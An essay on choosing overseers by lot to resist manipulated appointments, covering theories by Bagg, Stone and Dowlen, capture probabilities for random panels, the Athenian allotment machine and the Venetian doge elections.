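# Choosing overseers by lot as a defence against manipulated appointment

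## What a lottery removes from an appointment

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery. Its most familiar form today is the trial jury. Athens staffed its courts by lot, Venice alternated lotteries with votes to elect its head of state, and governments now use random selection to convene citizens' assemblies, in which residents hear evidence on a question and recommend a policy. Each of these procedures has a pool of people who can be chosen, a random draw from that pool, and a panel made up of the people drawn, who decide together.

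When an office is filled by lottery, neither the candidates' merits nor an interested party's efforts to get a favoured candidate in can affect the result. For some offices, preventing that influence matters more than selecting for merit. The clearest case is an overseer, a person with authority to approve, stop or correct what a powerful agent does. That authority does little good if the agent or its friends can decide who holds it. This problem has long existed with regulators and judges, and it would be harder to solve if the agent were an AI far more capable than any human.

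### How outsiders manipulate appointments

Outsiders can try to exploit an appointer's discretion over who gets an office. The political theorist Samuel Bagg describes the usual methods in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*. Private interests press the appointer to choose someone sympathetic, and once the official is in office they influence her through her career prospects. A regulator who hopes for a well-paid job in the industry she regulates has a motive to treat it gently, even if nobody makes her an explicit offer. Bagg also identifies a slower influence, since elected and appointed officials tend to come from one political class and share its blind spots.

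A sponsor can start even earlier, by grooming candidates years before the vacancy. Appointers look for predictable things, such as experience in the field, good references and a record of sound opinions, and a sponsor can supply all of them to a chosen person. The appointer may then choose in good faith from a shortlist on which every name suits the sponsor. The political theorists Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone remark in their 2013 discussion report, *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, that the people most eager to acquire political expertise are often those with the most to gain from corrupting the process.

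Letting voters choose the overseer moves the pressure onto the voters without removing it. Aristotle reports that the Greek city of Heraea replaced elections with lots because the men who solicited votes always won. *Ancient Heraea's Chance Battle Against Bribery* (The Historian's Hut, 2024) takes the soliciting to have included bribes. This is likely enough, but the line it quotes from Aristotle mentions only the soliciting.

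The convention that wrote the United States Constitution debated the same problem in 1787, when it tried to decide who should choose the president. Madison's notes of one day's debate, *Tuesday, July 24*, record Gouverneur Morris's complaint that a president whom the legislature both appointed and could impeach would be its "mere creature". Some delegates hoped to end this dependence by forbidding a second term. Others had suggested that gratitude for a past appointment would bind a president as tightly as hope of a future one, and a ban on reappointment would not remove that gratitude. James Wilson of Pennsylvania then proposed that up to fifteen members of the legislature, drawn by lot, withdraw at once and elect the president before they separated. Morris thought the scheme worth considering, saying "It would be better that chance should decide than intrigue", though Wilson admitted that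 he had not thought the idea through and still preferred a popular election.

Wilson's scheme draws electors by lot, so there is no appointer to press, pay or thank. Nobody can make promises to the electors in advance, because nobody, including the electors, knows who they will be. They also vote before anyone can reach them. Delannoi and colleagues likewise insist that those selected take office immediately and that someone control or monitor access to them. A lottery makes grooming a candidate rarely worthwhile. A sponsor who spends ten years preparing one person for a panel of 15 drawn from a pool of 15,000 has a one in a thousand chance of seeing that person seated.

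### Stone's argument: good reasons go out with the bad

Rufus King of Massachusetts gave Wilson the natural reply the same afternoon: "We ought to be governed by reason, not by chance." In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Peter Stone, a political theorist at Trinity College Dublin, agrees that a lottery shuts out reason and bases his defence of lotteries on that.

Stone argues, in Bagg's summary, that any procedure that lets good reasons influence a decision also lets in bad ones. An appointer who is free to weigh a candidate's competence is also free to weigh the candidate's usefulness to a friend, and an outsider usually cannot tell which decided the choice. No screening process can admit only the good reasons, because someone has to do the screening. A random draw excludes all reasons, good and bad, which Stone calls the sanitizing effect. According to the review of his book *The Luck of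 the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he therefore holds that a lottery is the proper method when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

The rule gives sensible answers at the extremes. Surgeons differ enormously in skill and their records can be checked, so nobody should pick one by lot. Almost any careful adult can count ballots, but every party to a disputed election has a strong motive to choose the counters, so a lottery prevents a lot of manipulation with little loss of skill. A small calculation helps with the cases in between. Suppose an honest appointer finds an overseer worth H, a random draw finds one worth R on average, and a corrupted appointer finds one worth B, with H > R > B. If the appointer is corrupt with probability q, an appointment is worth (1 − q)H + qB on average, and the lottery does better whenever q is greater than (H − R)/(H − B). With H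 = 10, R = 7 and B = 0, the two methods are equal at a 30% risk of corruption. If the task is so specialised that R falls to 2, the risk has to reach 80%. Two people who accept Stone's theory can therefore still disagree about a particular office, because they differ on how likely the appointer is to be corrupt or how much skill the office needs.

Delannoi and colleagues also have an answer to King. They argue that it is a fallacy of composition to infer that a whole process lacks reason because one stage of it does. People may have excellent reasons for putting a reasonless step in the middle of a procedure, and the panel can reason freely once it sits. Both good and bad reasons can also return before the draw, through the rule that says who may enter the pool.

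The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that Stone conflates two requirements, that no partiality should affect the choice and that everyone should have an equal chance. The philosopher Matt Cavanagh has argued that a choice can meet one without the other. Suppose an official divides a pool of 30 into two lists of 15 and tosses a coin to choose between them. Each person has an even chance of serving, but if the official put eight friends on each list, he controls the panel however the coin lands. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), a computer-science paper on selecting citizens' assemblies, describes a milder version of this problem in working software. Many different lotteries over whole panels give individuals identical chances, so requiring equal chances leaves the choice among those lotteries to implementation details. A defence against manipulation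 should ensure that nobody can predict or steer which people will sit together, which equal chances for individuals do not guarantee.

### Dowlen's thesis: lots against factions

Stone's argument is abstract. Oliver Dowlen reached a similar position by studying history, starting from a problem of oversight. Dowlen (2008) traces his book, *The Political Potential of Sortition*, to a 1994 proposal by a British group he belonged to, the Labour Committee for the Democratic Accountability of Secret Services. The group wanted randomly selected monitors to watch the secret services for human rights abuses. Keith Nilsen, who originated the proposal, thought it self-evident that random selection defeats factions, but Dowlen did not, so he went to the historical record to find out whether it does.

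In *Sorting Out Sortition*, Dowlen (2009) identifies the defining feature of every lottery as the "blind break", a central stage that involves no rational activity. People reason before it, when they design the scheme and assemble the pool, and after it, when those chosen take up their task. He calls the break itself "arational", meaning neither reasonable nor unreasonable. He argues that the best political use of this feature is to protect the selection of officers from anyone who would subvert it for private or partisan ends, whether a single tyrant or competing factions. Lots also make a government look impartial and open office to ordinary citizens, but he treats these as secondary benefits that follow from the protection.

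According to Bagg, lotteries made it difficult for anyone in Athens to promote followers systematically, kept factions from manipulating elections in the late medieval Italian republics, and shielded jury trials from powerful men in England and its American colonies. Bagg also cites research by Alexandra Cirone and Brenda Van Coppenolle on early parliamentary parties, which used lotteries to stop factions of self-interested politicians from taking control. The evidence is uneven. Delannoi and colleagues, including Dowlen, attribute this anti-factional purpose to the Italian cities without qualification, but only "arguably" to Athens. They also note that Athenians regarded public office as a good to which all citizens had an equal claim, which is a separate reason for sharing it out by lot. Dowlen accepts that a lottery will occasionally promote an unworthy candidate but, according to Democratic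 Audit's *Heads or Tails*, considers this preferable to the deep divisions that voting produces.

Most people who campaign for sortition today want a body that mirrors the population in age, sex, education and outlook, which scholars call descriptive representation, and they expect it to decide roughly as the people would. This aim calls for different institutions from those needed to resist factions. Delannoi and colleagues put the ideal size of a representative body at several hundred; Bagg thinks full representativeness typically takes thousands. Such a body must also be drawn from the whole population, and nobody may opt out, since volunteers differ from those who decline. Some advocates reject training for members because it would make them less like everyone else. A body meant to resist factions can do without all this. Twelve jurors or an Athenian board of ten cannot mirror a city,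 but a lottery can still prevent a faction from packing them. Bagg observes that most lotteries in history drew on small and unrepresentative pools and still served this purpose.

Dowlen and Stone both accept that lots can produce a representative body, but only Stone counts this as a use of the lottery's essential property. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), published on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, a critic sides with Dowlen. The critic argues that once an organiser has fixed how many women, pensioners or graduates the body needs, the places could go to volunteers or even be auctioned, and randomness serves only to keep the choice within each group clean. The critic regards a legislature that is a "portrait in miniature" of the people as an end in itself, one that Stone's theory does not really explain.

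Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone rank preventing corruption above representation, and for overseers they seem right. They doubt the case for representation because resembling people does not give anyone authority to act for them. Resembling a tenant, for example, does not entitle someone to sublet the tenant's apartment. They recommend using lotteries to choose impartial guardians of the political system, who protect its integrity and leave policymaking to others. Bagg has since based a proposal for citizen oversight juries on the same distinction. It would be welcome if a panel of guardians resembled the country, but the test is whether anyone could have stacked it.

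### Where influence can still enter

A fair draw protects only one step of an appointment, and an attacker who cannot manipulate the draw will try the other steps. An official who can add names to the pool or remove them regains much of the discretion that the lottery took away. Admitting only volunteers can also skew the pool, even if no official interferes. Delannoi and colleagues warn that small groups with extreme views may volunteer at high rates and end up with far more seats than their size warrants.

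The draw itself can be rigged. Bagg thinks this is difficult because lotteries are so simple and transparent that rival factions have trusted them even when they did not trust each other. Drawing lots from an urn in a public square is that simple and transparent, but drawing them with a computer program is less obviously so.

An attacker who waits until after the draw no longer has to corrupt a large part of the pool, since eight members of a panel of fifteen are enough. Bagg thinks the attacker has only crude tools at this stage, because ordinary people who serve for a few days have no career in office to protect. That leaves cash and threats, which are far easier to police than a tacit understanding about a future job.

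The last opening for an attacker is the information the panel receives. People who know nothing about a subject depend on whoever explains it to them, so an attacker who supplies the briefing does not need to control any members. Professionals can be influenced this way too. Bagg cites research on regulators who must get their facts from the industry they supervise and often end up favouring it by default. A more open-ended task requires the panel's members to learn more, which gives more power to the people who teach them.

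### The arithmetic of capture

Bagg uses "capture" broadly, for the many ways wealthy and powerful actors bend public policy. A narrower definition can be used in calculations. Under this definition, a decision-making body is captured when enough of its members serve an outside interest to determine its decisions.

Let the pool contain N people, M of whom the attacker controls. The draw picks a panel of n, with every possible panel equally likely, and t votes carry a decision. On a panel of 15 that decides by simple majority, t is 8. Write C(N,n) for the number of ways to choose n people out of N, which is also the number of possible panels. To make a panel with exactly x corrupted members, take x people from the M corrupted ones and the other n − x from the N − M honest ones. There are C(M,x) × C(N−M,n−x) ways to do this. Dividing by the number of possible panels gives the probability of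 exactly x corrupted members, and adding up every x large enough to win gives the chance of capture:

P(capture) = Σ C(M,x) · C(N−M,n−x) / C(N,n), for x from t to n

The probability that an attacker controls a majority of a randomly drawn panel is the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution. For example, if 4 people in a pool of 10 are corrupted and the panel has 3 members, the attacker needs 2 votes to win. Of the 120 possible panels, 36 contain two corrupted members and 4 contain three, so the attacker wins in 40 of them, or one time in three.

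In a pool of many thousands, drawing one name hardly changes the odds for the next, so the result depends only on the corrupted share of the pool and the size of the panel.

| Corrupted share of a large pool | Chance of capture, panel of 15 (8 votes win) | Chance of capture, panel of 101 (51 votes win) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 5% | about 0.0013%, or once in 80,000 draws |
| 45% | about 35% | about 16% |
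| 60% | about 79% | about 98% |

A large random panel protects against an attacker who controls a minority of the pool but not against one who controls a majority, because a large sample stays close to the proportions of its pool. If 30% of the pool is corrupted, a panel of 101 has about 30 corrupted members on average, give or take 5, so a corrupted majority is very unlikely. A panel of 15 has 4.5 on average, give or take about 2, so a corrupted majority can occur by chance. If 60% of the pool is corrupted, the attacker is more likely to get a majority on a panel of 101 than on a panel of 15. If exactly half is corrupted, the attacker has an even chance of a majority on a panel of any odd size.

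An attacker with 45% of the pool (the middle row) holds only a minority, but still captures a panel of 101 about one time in six. Bringing that risk back down to one in 80,000 would require a panel of around 1,750 members, far too many for a discussion.

These figures also slightly overstate the protection a lottery gives. They are based on treating a panel as safe whenever corrupted members fall short of a majority, which assumes that the honest members always vote together against them. If 30 members of a panel of 101 vote as a bloc, they need only 21 of the other 71 to win, and on a close question they will often get them. Requiring more than a simple majority makes it harder for the attacker to force a decision through but easier to block one.

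The formula also settles an argument that the delegates of 1787 left open. King objected that the lot in Wilson's plan might give one state a majority of the electors, and Morris answered, according to Madison's notes, that the chances against it were "almost infinite". The Constitution gave Virginia the largest delegation in the first Congress, with 10 of the 65 seats in the House and 2 of the 26 in the Senate. If fifteen electors were drawn by lot from those 91 seats, the chance that eight or more would be Virginians is about one in 37,000, so Morris was right that the risk was very small, though he exaggerated.

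Elbridge Gerry raised a different objection, which Morris's odds do not address. He feared that the lot would fall on "a set of unworthy men", who would saddle the country with an unworthy president. A draw will seldom give such men a majority if they are few, but if they make up most of the legislature, a larger draw makes their majority more certain. The same holds for a pool of ordinary citizens. Delannoi and colleagues call a citizen-wide pool "almost impossible to corrupt", which is surely correct if the attacker has to bribe people one by one. But M in the formula counts everyone who would serve the attacker's interest for any reason, including unpaid people who sincerely believe what the attacker has led them to believe.

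## The Athenian courts and the allotment machine

The capture formula assumes that every possible panel is equally likely. In fourth-century Athens, officials had to ensure this by hand on every court day, in front of a crowd that included men with reasons to cheat. The city chose 6,000 jurors by lot each year, and on the morning of a trial it drew the jury from among them, usually about 500 men for a public case. In *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms*, the classicist Kellam Conover (2014) asks how anyone could bribe such a body. By the formula, an attacker who had bought 40% of the 6,000 would get a majority on a jury of 501 about once in a million draws. Yet Athenians repeatedly complained of corruption in their courts and kept changing the procedure to stop it.

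The fullest account of the procedure is in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from about the 320s BC, traditionally attributed to Aristotle but possibly written by one of his pupils. Chapters 63 to 66 follow the jurors from the entrance to their seats. At several points the treatise gives the reason for a rule, and Conover counts four places where that reason is to keep someone from corrupting the jury.

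### A court morning

Athens divided its citizens into ten tribes, and each tribe had its own entrance to the courts. The nine archons, the chief magistrates of the year, each ran the lottery for one tribe, and a clerk ran it for the tenth. Any citizen over thirty could serve as a juror if he owed the state no money and had not lost his civic rights. A man who served without being qualified faced trial. If the court fined him, he stayed in prison until he had paid the fine and the old debt.

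Each juror brought a ticket bearing his name, his father's name, his deme (the village or city district where he was registered) and a Greek letter from alpha to kappa. The letter showed which of his tribe's ten sections he belonged to. Aristotle describes boxwood tickets, but the many that archaeologists have found are bronze. A named ticket made it harder to enter the lottery twice or to send a friend instead.

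Ten chests stood at the entrance, one for each letter, and each juror dropped his ticket into the chest that matched his own. An attendant shook the chests and the archon drew one ticket from each. The man whose ticket was drawn became the ticket-hanger for his section and was guaranteed a place on a jury. He took the remaining tickets from the chest and hung them in a column marked with the section's letter. Aristotle explains that a permanent ticket-hanger "might tamper with the results". A litigant would have had weeks to bribe a permanent official, but had no time to bribe one chosen just before the work began.

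The columns belonged to a kleroterion, or allotment machine. Older translations of the treatise have "rooms" here because scholars once thought that the word meant a room. According to Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, the archaeologist Sterling Dow corrected this in the 1930s. Dow was studying marble blocks covered in rows of slots, with decrees carved on their backs. One decree ordered a secretary to inscribe it on a "kleroterion of stone", so the word had to mean the block itself. The slots held the tickets, and a tube ran down the left side. Each tribe had two machines with five columns each, which gave every section a column.

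The archon now poured black and white dice into the tube, and they came out at the bottom one at a time. Each die decided one row, which held one ticket from each of the five columns. If the die was white, all five men served that day, and if it was black, they took back their tickets and left. The archon used one white die for every five jurors he needed. Since the tickets were already hanging when the dice fell, neither the ticket-hanger nor the jurors could know in advance which rows would be chosen.

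A second lottery decided where each man would sit. When the crier called his name, the juror drew a counter from a vase. The counter bore a letter, from lambda onwards, that stood for one of the courts sitting that day. He held it up to the archon, who dropped the juror's ticket into a chest for that court. Aristotle says the purpose was to make it "impossible for any one to collect the jurors of his choice" in one court. Officials then took the chest to the court and used the tickets to call up the jurors and pay them. A man who slipped into a different court would not have been paid there, because his ticket would have been elsewhere.

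An attendant handed each juror a staff in the colour of his assigned court. The same colour was painted on the lintel of the court's door, so a mismatched staff revealed any juror who went through the wrong door.

After the jurors sat down, two junior archons, themselves picked by lot, drew a court from one box and a magistrate from another, so no magistrate knew beforehand where he would preside. Magistrates brought their own cases to court, so this draw must also have helped decide which jury heard which case. Each presiding magistrate then drew one juror's ticket from each tribe and picked five of the ten, one man to run the water-clock that timed the speeches and four to count the votes. Aristotle says this kept anyone from making arrangements with the timekeeper or the vote-counters in advance.

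### Fifty jurors from one machine

Suppose a machine holds five columns of 40 tickets, 200 men in all, and the archon needs 50 jurors from it. Leaving aside the places reserved for the ticket-hangers, he loads 10 white dice and 30 black ones, one for each row. Every man has a chance of 10 in 40, or one in four.

A group's chances depend on how the tickets are arranged, because the men in one row are chosen or rejected together. Suppose five friends belong to the five different sections on the machine. If the ticket-hangers hang the tickets in random order, the chance that all five friends are chosen is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand. If they put all five in the same row, the chance is one in four. In both cases, each friend's own chance is one in four and the average number chosen is 1.25. An audit of individual chances would therefore miss the manipulation, as it could in the modern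 selection software that de Azevedo and Gölz describe.

To exploit it, a cheat needed help from five ticket-hangers, each drawn that morning from a different chest. He also had to get past the second lottery. If three courts of equal size were sitting, five men from one row would all reach a particular court about once in 243 draws. Even with five corrupt ticket-hangers, he would get his five friends into the court he wanted about once in a thousand mornings, and they would hold only five votes among several hundred.

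Aristotle does not describe how the archon mixed the dice. The tickets hung in front of the archon, so if he could control the order in which the dice fell, he could have chosen whichever rows he wanted. The counters drawn from the vase would still have scattered the men he chose among the courts.

Nobody has found a machine from Aristotle's day. Demont thinks the machines of the early fourth century were probably wooden. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, notes that most surviving machines are Hellenistic, and he dates several to the 160s BC, when Athens seems to have overhauled its equipment. One of them has 300 slots in six columns and probably served to draw the city's Council. The five-column court machine is therefore a reconstruction that combines Aristotle's text with stones about 160 years younger. Historians have largely accepted it. Bishop (1970),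 in *The Cleroterium*, reported that nobody had re-examined Dow's work in three decades, and he was uneasy only about small mechanical details.

### From fixed juries to a daily draw

The procedure of the 320s replaced several earlier ones. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, from the 420s, the jurors are old army comrades from neighbouring communities. Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, infers that in those years the city assigned each such group to one court for a long period. Anyone with an upcoming case could find out who would hear it and approach them at home.

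The best-known story of a bribed Athenian jury is that of Anytus, a general who was tried for losing the outpost of Pylos. According to chapter 27 of the *Constitution*, in the translation on IntraText, he escaped by bribing the jurors and was the first man to do so. The chapter links the episode to jury pay, which Pericles had introduced. Critics complained that after this reform common people volunteered to serve and men of better position did not. The order of events is weak evidence for the implied conclusion that jurors sold their votes because they were poor, since Athens had been paying jurors for decades before Anytus stood trial.

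Conover is persuaded by the historian George Calhoun's argument that bribery of the courts could run through Athens' political clubs, whose members helped one another in lawsuits. A club could have carried an offer to many jurors without the defendant meeting them, and a jury with fixed membership would have made this much easier.

Nobody knows how many jurors Anytus paid, but he did not need to bribe a majority. With fifty bribed men on a jury of 501, a defendant needs only 201 votes from the other 451, less than 45%. If he knows in advance who will sit, he has to bribe only fifty men. If the city draws the jury on the morning of the trial from a full turnout of 6,000, he has to bribe about 600 to expect fifty on the jury. To save money, he could offer to pay only those who were chosen, but he would still have to tell 600 people about the bribe. Any citizen could prosecute a man for bribing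 a court, and the penalty was death.

Carawan argues that by the late 390s the city had moved to a two-stage draw. Once a year, officials used allotment machines in local centres to choose the jurors and gave each man a token with his section letter. On each court day, a simple lottery in the agora, the central square, matched letters with courts, and each section served together. A litigant could no longer tell in advance which section would hear his case.

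Jurors soon learned to cheat this system too. A character in Aristophanes' *Wealth*, staged in 388 BC, jokes that regular jurors are "keen to be inscribed in many letters". A man with several tickets could present whichever letter was needed that day. He would serve and collect his fee more often, and he had a better chance of sitting on a case in which someone was offering bribes. Athens introduced bronze tickets around 378 BC, but Carawan thinks men still acquired or forged spare ones.

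In Carawan's reconstruction, the city then moved the machines to the agora. Jurors had to report to the area set aside for their own part of the tribe, so a second ticket from somewhere else was of little use. A riddle by the comic poet Eubulus, from around 370 BC, describes a hollow statue that gives birth to men "one by one", which Carawan takes to be the machine sending jurors to their courts individually. By about 330, the officials were drawing lots for a whole tribe together, as Aristotle describes.

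Carawan has to rely heavily on jokes for this sequence, and a joke about corrupt jurors does not show how many there were, so his details could easily be wrong. It is more certain that between *Wasps* and Aristotle's treatise the Athenians went from juries that a litigant could know in advance to juries chosen only on the morning of the trial.

It is harder to say whether this reduced bribery. Conover thinks it is impossible to measure how well the reforms worked overall, though he sees signs that Athenian corruption shifted over time towards less disruptive forms. In 346/5 BC, some decades after the city began to draw juries in the agora, it re-enrolled every citizen because people feared that corrupt citizenship trials had let foreigners onto the registers. This is evidence only of suspicion. No record survives of anyone using the special lawsuits against judicial bribery. A guest post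 on the Global Anticorruption Blog, *Lessons from Athenians' Efforts to Define Corruption* (2021), argues that the Athenians failed to lower bribery rates but did better at making their institutions democratic.

### Whether the Athenians needed so many lots

Carawan remarks that the successive lotteries in Aristotle's account "seem redundant", but the machine determines who serves and the vase of counters determines where. The section letters are more puzzling. Dow assumed that the city gave them out at random. If so, sorting a tribe into ten sections before the draw adds nothing to the randomness of the dice. Dow also wondered why, if the officials wanted to save time, they did not build machines with ten columns and let each die decide for ten men.

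Carawan argues that the letters depended on where a man lived. Each tribe combined three districts, one in the city, one on the coast and one inland. If local officials assigned letters by deme, any row of five tickets would include at least one from each district, and the juries would be balanced by region. He cites a speech of 348 BC in which the speaker assumes that two men with the same name and deme would have identical tickets. Those were not jurors' tickets, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

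If Carawan is right, the letters also made collusion harder. Neighbours would share a letter, so their tickets would hang in the same column and no single white die could select two of them. Conover reaches a similar conclusion, observing that the procedure split the jurors by tribe and then by letter, the two groupings that conspirators could most easily have used.

A step that added no randomness may still have had a use. The classicist Victor Bers, whose views Conover and Carawan both discuss, treats the morning's allotment as a ritual that reassured people outside the jury about the number and honesty of the men inside. Conover thinks the ritual mattered more for the jurors themselves. A man arrived with his neighbours, but several lotteries separated him from them, and he carried a coloured staff to a seat among strangers. Conover believes this taught him to judge with detachment. The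 two readings are compatible with each other and with the reasons Aristotle gives, though it is difficult to see how anyone could test them now.

### Equality, religion and bribery

Historians also disagree about why the Athenians used lots. Plato and Aristotle both treated selection by lot as a mark of democracy, because it shares office among equals. The nineteenth-century historian Fustel de Coulanges thought that its basis was religious and that the lot revealed a god's choice. Mogens Herman Hansen, a leading modern historian of Athenian democracy, replied that no reliable source clearly proves that the selection of officials by lot began as a religious practice. He thought the Athenians used lots to prevent any one person from taking control of the state.

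Demont revives the argument that allotment had religious origins. In Homer, the Greeks pray before they shake lots in a helmet to choose a champion. In Plato's *Laws*, the main speaker lists seven claims to rule and ends with the lot, the one that the gods love. But he later calls the equality of the lot inferior to equality based on merit, and recommends using the lot a little to avoid the hostility of the masses. Athens allotted offices in the sanctuary of Theseus, and some of the surviving machines may have stood on consecrated ground. Demont concludes that allotment was originally aristocratic and religious, and that Athens gradually made it democratic by widening the pool. The *Constitution* credits the lawgiver Solon, in the early sixth century, with a lottery for the nine archons among forty preselected candidates. Demont finds this plausible as long as the lottery is not understood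 as democratic.

Conover mentions another possibility, that lots began as a way to reduce competition for office among elite families. This is close to Dowlen's thesis, and Solon's lottery would fit it well, since forty prominent men who accept a draw for nine posts have less reason to fight over them.

Much of this dispute concerns how the practice began, and its purpose could have changed later. The evidence for the courts of the 320s is more direct. The coloured staffs and the last-minute choice of ticket-hangers make most sense as precautions against cheating, which is the reason Aristotle gives for them. A belief that a god guided the dice would explain the solemnity of the morning but hardly the staffs, and a single fair draw would have satisfied a concern for equality. The Athenians could still have valued the equality and felt the presence of the gods, and either would have made a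 losing candidate more willing to accept the result.

### Checks on officials chosen by lot

Athens also filled several hundred offices a year by lot, mostly on boards of ten whose members served for one year. It elected its generals and a few financial officials, whose work required particular skill. The officials chosen by lot handled public money, inspected markets and ran the prison. The city did not rely on the lottery alone to keep them honest.

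The first problem was who entered the draw. Athens had once divided some of the posts it filled by lot among the demes. Aristotle reports that the demes "used to sell" them, so the city began to draw these officials from whole tribes instead. He does not explain how the sales worked, but a deme could be very small (there were 139 of them), so a few neighbours could probably agree on who would put his name forward, making the draw a formality. A whole tribe was too large for that. The demes kept only the seats on the Council and the guards of the dockyards.

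Every official then faced a scrutiny before he took office. The nine archons went through it twice, before the Council of 500 and again before a court, and other officials only before a court. The examiners asked an archon about his family and conduct rather than his ability to do the job: who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tombs lay, and whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on the military expeditions required of him. He had to produce witnesses, and the examiners then asked whether anyone wished to accuse him.

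At one time, if no accuser came forward, a single member of the court cast a formal vote. By Aristotle's day all the jurors had to vote, so that they could still reject a dishonest candidate who had got rid of his accusers. The archons then swore to take no presents on account of their office, or to dedicate a golden statue if they did.

The city also limited repeat service. A man could hold a military office any number of times, but he could sit on the Council only twice and hold any other office only once. This gave an outsider little reason to spend years cultivating an official, and nobody could promise an official a second term. Demont finds traces of the rule in the bronze tickets, many of which the city re-engraved for new owners. On one of them, the name of Diodoros of Phrearrhioi is engraved over that of Phainippos of Oe. The two men belonged to different tribes, so the ticket probably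 went back to a central office before Diodoros received it.

A year was still long enough for some influence to build up. The Council of 500, which Athens drew by lot annually, used to judge the plans for public buildings and the contract for the robe of Athena. The city transferred these decisions to a jury drawn from the courts because people thought the Council had shown favouritism. The members of both bodies were chosen by lot, but contractors had months to get to know the councillors and only hours to get to know the jurors.

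Athens audited its officials both during their year in office and after it. Ten councillors chosen by lot checked the accounts of officials in each prytany, a tenth of the year. When a man left office, he gave his accounts to a separate board of ten auditors, also chosen by lot, who brought them before a jury of 501. If the jury convicted him of embezzlement or of taking bribes, he repaid ten times the sum, and Conover adds that a bribe-taker could be put to death. For three days after he passed the audit, anyone could still write a charge against him on a whitened tablet and give it to an examiner, who sat during market hours beside the statue of the tribe's hero.

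The scrutiny and the audit both ended before a jury, whose verdict could not be appealed. Anyone who could reliably pack a jury could therefore have got his friends through the scrutiny and protected them at the audit, so the Athenians had good reason to take more care over the morning draw for jurors than over any other lottery in the city.

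## Alternating lots and votes in the election of the Doge

Athens drew most of its officials by lot and relied on scrutinies and audits to catch the bad ones. Venice used lots to choose the electors of its head of state, the doge, because it did not want to leave the choice of the doge himself to chance. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, every election went through ten rounds in which lotteries alternated with votes.

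The doge held office for life. The nobles gradually stripped him of most of his independent power. For example, he could not receive gifts, leave the city without permission or open letters of state unless his councillors were present (Da Mosto, *Doge*, 1937). But he presided over every council and could propose any law, so an able doge still had considerable influence. Each of the great families therefore had reason to fear that a rival would hold the post for life.

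### The reforms of 1172, 1178 and 1229

According to Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, a popular assembly had the right to elect the doge until 1172. After the assassination of Doge Vitale II Michiel that year, the right passed to eleven electors appointed by the Great Council, a new assembly of noblemen. In 1178 the Council began to name four men instead. These four chose forty electors, each of whom needed the approval of three of the four, and the forty elected the doge by simple majority. In 1229 the forty split evenly and had to settle the election by drawing lots, so Venice added a forty-first elector.

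Under the rules of 1178, four men named the forty electors, so a faction with three allies among them could name all forty. The reform of 1268 still had electors choose other electors, but put lotteries between the votes.

### The ten rounds

Each round except the last produced a college, a group of electors who took part in the next round.

| Round | Method | Number chosen | Approvals each needed |
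|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 | – |
| 2 | Lot, from the 30 | 9 | – |
| 3 | Vote by the 9 | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot, from the 40 | 12 | – |
| 5 | Vote by the 12 | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot, from the 25 | 9 | – |
| 7 | Vote by the 9 | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot, from the 45 | 11 | – |
| 9 | Vote by the 11 | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote by the 41 | the doge | 25 of 41 |

Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* contains an old account of the first election under these rules, which made Lorenzo Tiepolo doge. Officials prepared a wax ball for every man in the Great Council and hid a slip of parchment with the word "Lector" inside thirty of them. Each man took a ball, and the officials broke it open in front of everyone. The thirty winners repeated the process to leave nine. In the later draws, an eleven-year-old child drew a ball from a hat for each man as the officials named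 him. The chronicler says the twelve needed eight approvals for each of their choices, whereas modern historians say nine.

If the draws are fair, the first two rounds, which pick thirty men from the Council and then nine from the thirty, give every man the same chance as drawing nine directly. In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, the computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann suggest a practical reason for the extra round. The Council had about 480 eligible members in 1268, and 480 balls are hard to mix properly in one urn, while thirty are easy to mix.

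According to Walsh and Xia's *Venetian Elections and Lot-based Voting Rules*, when the nine chose the forty, the first four men nominated five people each and the other five nominated four each. Walsh and Xia also report that nobody who had sat in a college of nine, eleven or twelve could join the final forty-one, so the eleven could not choose themselves.

No college could contain two members of the same family. Once the lot had picked a man, officials removed his relatives from the rest of that draw. Da Mosto dates the rule for the final college of forty-one only to 1473, when Venice also barred the candidates' relatives from that college. Without such a rule, a family with many sons in the Council would have had many chances in every lottery.

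According to Molinari, Venetian officials also shut the electors in a wing of the ducal palace until they had elected a doge. The windows were boarded up, beds and a kitchen were provided, and the electors could not communicate with anyone outside. The first nine rounds took three days on average, and the last could take a few hours or several weeks. The average length of a whole election rose from a little over three days in the fifteenth century to twelve in the first half of the seventeenth. The longest conclave, which elected Nicolò Donà in 1618, took thirty days.

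### What the lots, votes and thresholds do

The lots hide the identity of the final electors. A briber who starts before the election has 480 men to consider, and the forty-one electors are not chosen until the eleven name them. Nobody knows who the eleven are until the draw in round eight, when they are already inside the palace. Uckelman and Uckelman, in *Strategy and Manipulation in Medieval Elections*, find the same approach elsewhere. Medieval cities had no theory of how to design a voting rule that resists manipulation, so they made it hard to find out who would vote. Bologna and Siena, for example, required the election to be held immediately after the electors were chosen.

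A lottery alone would give the vote to foolish and sensible nobles alike. The votes add judgement, because every man in the colleges of 40, 25, 45 and 41 needed the approval of at least three-quarters of a smaller group. But a vote also lets whoever controls the smaller group pack the larger one. The next lottery cuts the college down at random, so a faction that did well in one round may do badly in the next.

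The supermajorities limit the packing. If five of the nine belonged to one faction and a simple majority were enough, those five could name all forty members of the next college and would control every later round. Because each name needs seven approvals, the five have to bargain with the other four for two more votes. Mowbray and Gollmann noticed that every threshold before the last round is three-quarters of the college, rounded up, which extends the old rule of three out of four. These thresholds also stop two or three smaller factions from combining to shut out the largest one.

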